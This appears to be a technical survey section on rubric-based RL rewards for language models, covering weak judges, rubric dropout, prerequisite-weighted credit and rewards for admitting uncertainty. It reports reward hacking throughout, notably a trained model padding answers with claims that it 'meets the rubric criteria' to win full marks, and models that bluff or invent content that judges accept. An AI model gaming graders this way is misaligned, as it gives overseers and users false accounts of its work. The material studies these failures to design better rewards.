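Training with any reward in the table left the model well below its starting score on appropriateness. The untrained model scored high partly because it gave cautious answers that missed most of the detailed criteria, so some loss might be acceptable in exchange for better coverage. But a model trained to imitate ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, reached 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Its score on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's barely fell. Despite that drop, a developer who already has good answers should try imitation before building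 a reward.

The weighted sum was less harmful outside medicine. On a separate set of general appropriateness criteria, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered little of the loss, and ProRubric's rewritten groups did better. ProRubric also did slightly worse than the weighted sum on a benchmark of research questions that call for broad answers.

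### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

A few months earlier, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had found a similar reversal and explained it differently in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' verdicts.

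The training judge accepts some criteria that it did not accept at the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three checking models reject.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, most of the model's apparent improvement by the end was not real. The strong judge was much harder to exploit, but it made the same kinds of mistakes. Of 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria, the largest group (32.9%) had two requirements, and the answer met only one. In another 21.1%, the answer was on the right topic but did not meet the criterion.

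The largest category is a concern for anyone who plans to group rubric lines, because a judge that misses half of a two-part criterion may also miss one line in a group of eight. Grading each line separately would avoid this, but the judge's false rejections would then add up as they do under strict grading.

A stronger judge also didn't improve the answers overall. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

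Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics had too few criteria about what to avoid. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include and fell slightly for things to avoid. They point out that this is only a correlation, and they ran each setting once.

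#### Missing criteria or a bad sum

In an experiment relevant to both explanations, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

| Reward | Without the new criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |

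The weighted sum had lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Adding the missing criterion to the sum recovered 8.2 of those points, and regrouping the existing criteria without changing their wording recovered about as many. Doing both with ProRubric recovered 17.1. So neither the missing criterion nor the weighted sum explains the whole loss.

This test probably overstates the support for the missing-criteria explanation, because the new line requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. The line also seems to have worked more by discouraging length than by catching mistakes. Still, the two explanations are compatible. Extra material earns points because the scores are added together, and it loses none because no criterion forbids it. Neither remedy recovered the remaining 11 points.

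The science results are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in science too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model's science answers in 90% of decided pairs, while another preferred them in 1%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges apparently disagreed about whether the extra material was worth reading.

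### Making the reward harder to exploit

#### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) keeps the weighted sum but leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question are graded on the same shortened rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only at steps that include that criterion.

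Near-duplicate criteria weaken this protection. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting and the developer drops each independently with probability 0.5, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block improved the results further.

They trained Qwen3-8B with a cheap judge and tested it every 20 steps with a stronger one. The table gives the stronger judge's scores.

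| | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the best checkpoint of the model trained on the full rubric scored ten points higher than the dropout model did late in training. Testing regularly with a better judge and keeping the best checkpoint therefore matters more than dropout, but a developer can do both.

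#### Prerequisites

Some criteria make sense only if the answer meets another one first. Advice on what to tell the ambulance crew is of little use in an answer that never says to call an ambulance. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, draw a graph of such relations for each rubric and reduce the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite is probably unmet. With one prerequisite, the formula is:

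credit = p × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

Here p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the score for its prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit kept if the prerequisite fails. λ is 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for criteria that apply only when the other one holds. With p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the credit is about 0.25. The plain weighted sum would give 0.9, and a hard rule requiring the prerequisite would give 0.

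Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 66.4 on three benchmarks with the weighted sum, 72.6 with reduced credit and 64.0 with the hard rule. Lv and colleagues think the hard rule did worst because one mistaken rejection removes valid credit for every point that depends on the rejected one. Their training judge was a small model, so such mistakes were probably common.

The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the good results for all-or-nothing groups. The benchmark scores here come from rubrics much like those used in training, so they measure coverage more than appropriateness. But people who compared answers blind preferred reduced credit to the weighted sum in 73% of the pairs where they could choose a better answer.

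#### Claims of success

An answer can also earn credit by claiming to meet the rubric. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate answers that a teacher had written with access to the rubric, then trained it on rubric rewards in science. After 600 steps, 75.2% of its answers contained references to the rubric or praise for their own correctness and structure. The judge gave full marks to one answer that omitted a required derivation in statistical physics, included a claim that the derivation was complete, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria."

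When the researchers told the same judge not to credit such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another model, which had first learned from a teacher's corrections to its answers, rarely made such claims, and its score barely changed.

Judges often give credit for missing content even without such boasts. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that a judge had accepted as meeting a criterion and deleted all the content that met it. GPT-4o-mini still accepted 82.0% of them and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. To counter this, they have the judge score whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it, and then use the lowest score. A developer can run the same deletion test on a judge before using it in training.

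### Rewarding a model for admitting a gap

Suppose a model writing the merger memo can settle eight of the nine legal issues. It could say that it couldn't settle the ninth, silently leave it out, or make something up. A strict pass gives an honest admission zero, the same as an omission or invention that the judge catches. Since the judge sometimes misses an omission or accepts an invention, training slightly favours dishonesty. A weighted sum has the same bias, because an admission loses the points for the ninth issue while an invention may win them.

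*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about short factual questions. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is never worse on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper score answers this way.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers and a confidence threshold t stated in the question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is:

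p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points when t is 0.9.

Rewarding a model for admitting it doesn't know has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an admission earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which are the scores under the penalty scheme. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, so both schemes produce identical training.

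#### Tests on short questions

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) compared a binary reward with one that gives a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting that it doesn't know and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows averages over four question sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with access to retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Admitted not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
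| Right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Right, wrong or admitted | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated admissions of not knowing. Compared with it, the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

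*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit for admitting uncertainty reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a pass-or-fail reward that doesn't punish admitted uncertainty. After training with this reward, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one test of obscure facts. A model could earn full marks under such a reward by never answering, but a penalty for drifting from the original model kept the trained model's accuracy at its original level.

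A fixed three-way reward can also lead a model to admit ignorance on every question, as *KARL* (2026) describes. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and admissions, so GRPO reinforces the admissions. If seven answers are wrong and one is an admission, the admission gets an advantage of +2.65, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. The model may stop attempting answers before it has produced any right ones. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the credit for declining a question at one minus the model's estimated chance of answering it correctly, and reduces that credit when the model declines too often.

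A model can also state how confident it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the reward, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.70 on average if it claims certainty and 0.21, the minimum, if it says 30%.

#### Gaps in long outputs

These experiments used short-answer questions, and long documents are harder to handle. The best model on Harvey's legal benchmark completes about 27% of the tasks, so with a threshold of 50%, it should label most of its memos unreliable. That would be honest but not much use to a lawyer. Admitting which part is missing would be more helpful, so the reward should depend on whether the memo correctly identifies that part.

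The table shows a strict pass with an added credit of 0.3 for a correct admission. It assumes that all nine issues have equal weight and that the judge misses 5% of silent omissions and accepts 20% of inventions. These figures are made up.

| What the memo does about the ninth issue | Strict pass | Weighted sum | Strict pass with credit for admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that it is unsettled | 0 | 0.889 | 0.30 |
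| Leaves it out silently | 0.05 | 0.894 | 0.05 |
| Makes something up | 0.20 | 0.911 | 0.20 |

Honesty earns more than bluffing only in the last column. The credit for honesty has to be higher than the chance that a bluff succeeds. It also has to be lower than the chance that a serious attempt succeeds, or the model will stop attempting hard problems. If bluffs succeed more often than serious attempts, no fixed credit meets both conditions, and the developer needs a better judge or easier tasks.

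The judge also has to check that the gap is real. Otherwise the model can attach the same disclaimer to every memo and earn the credit whenever something happens to be missing. DeepSeekMath-V2 similarly rewards accurate self-assessment of proofs. To avoid the collapse that *KARL* describes, a developer could introduce the credit only once the model completes some memos without it.
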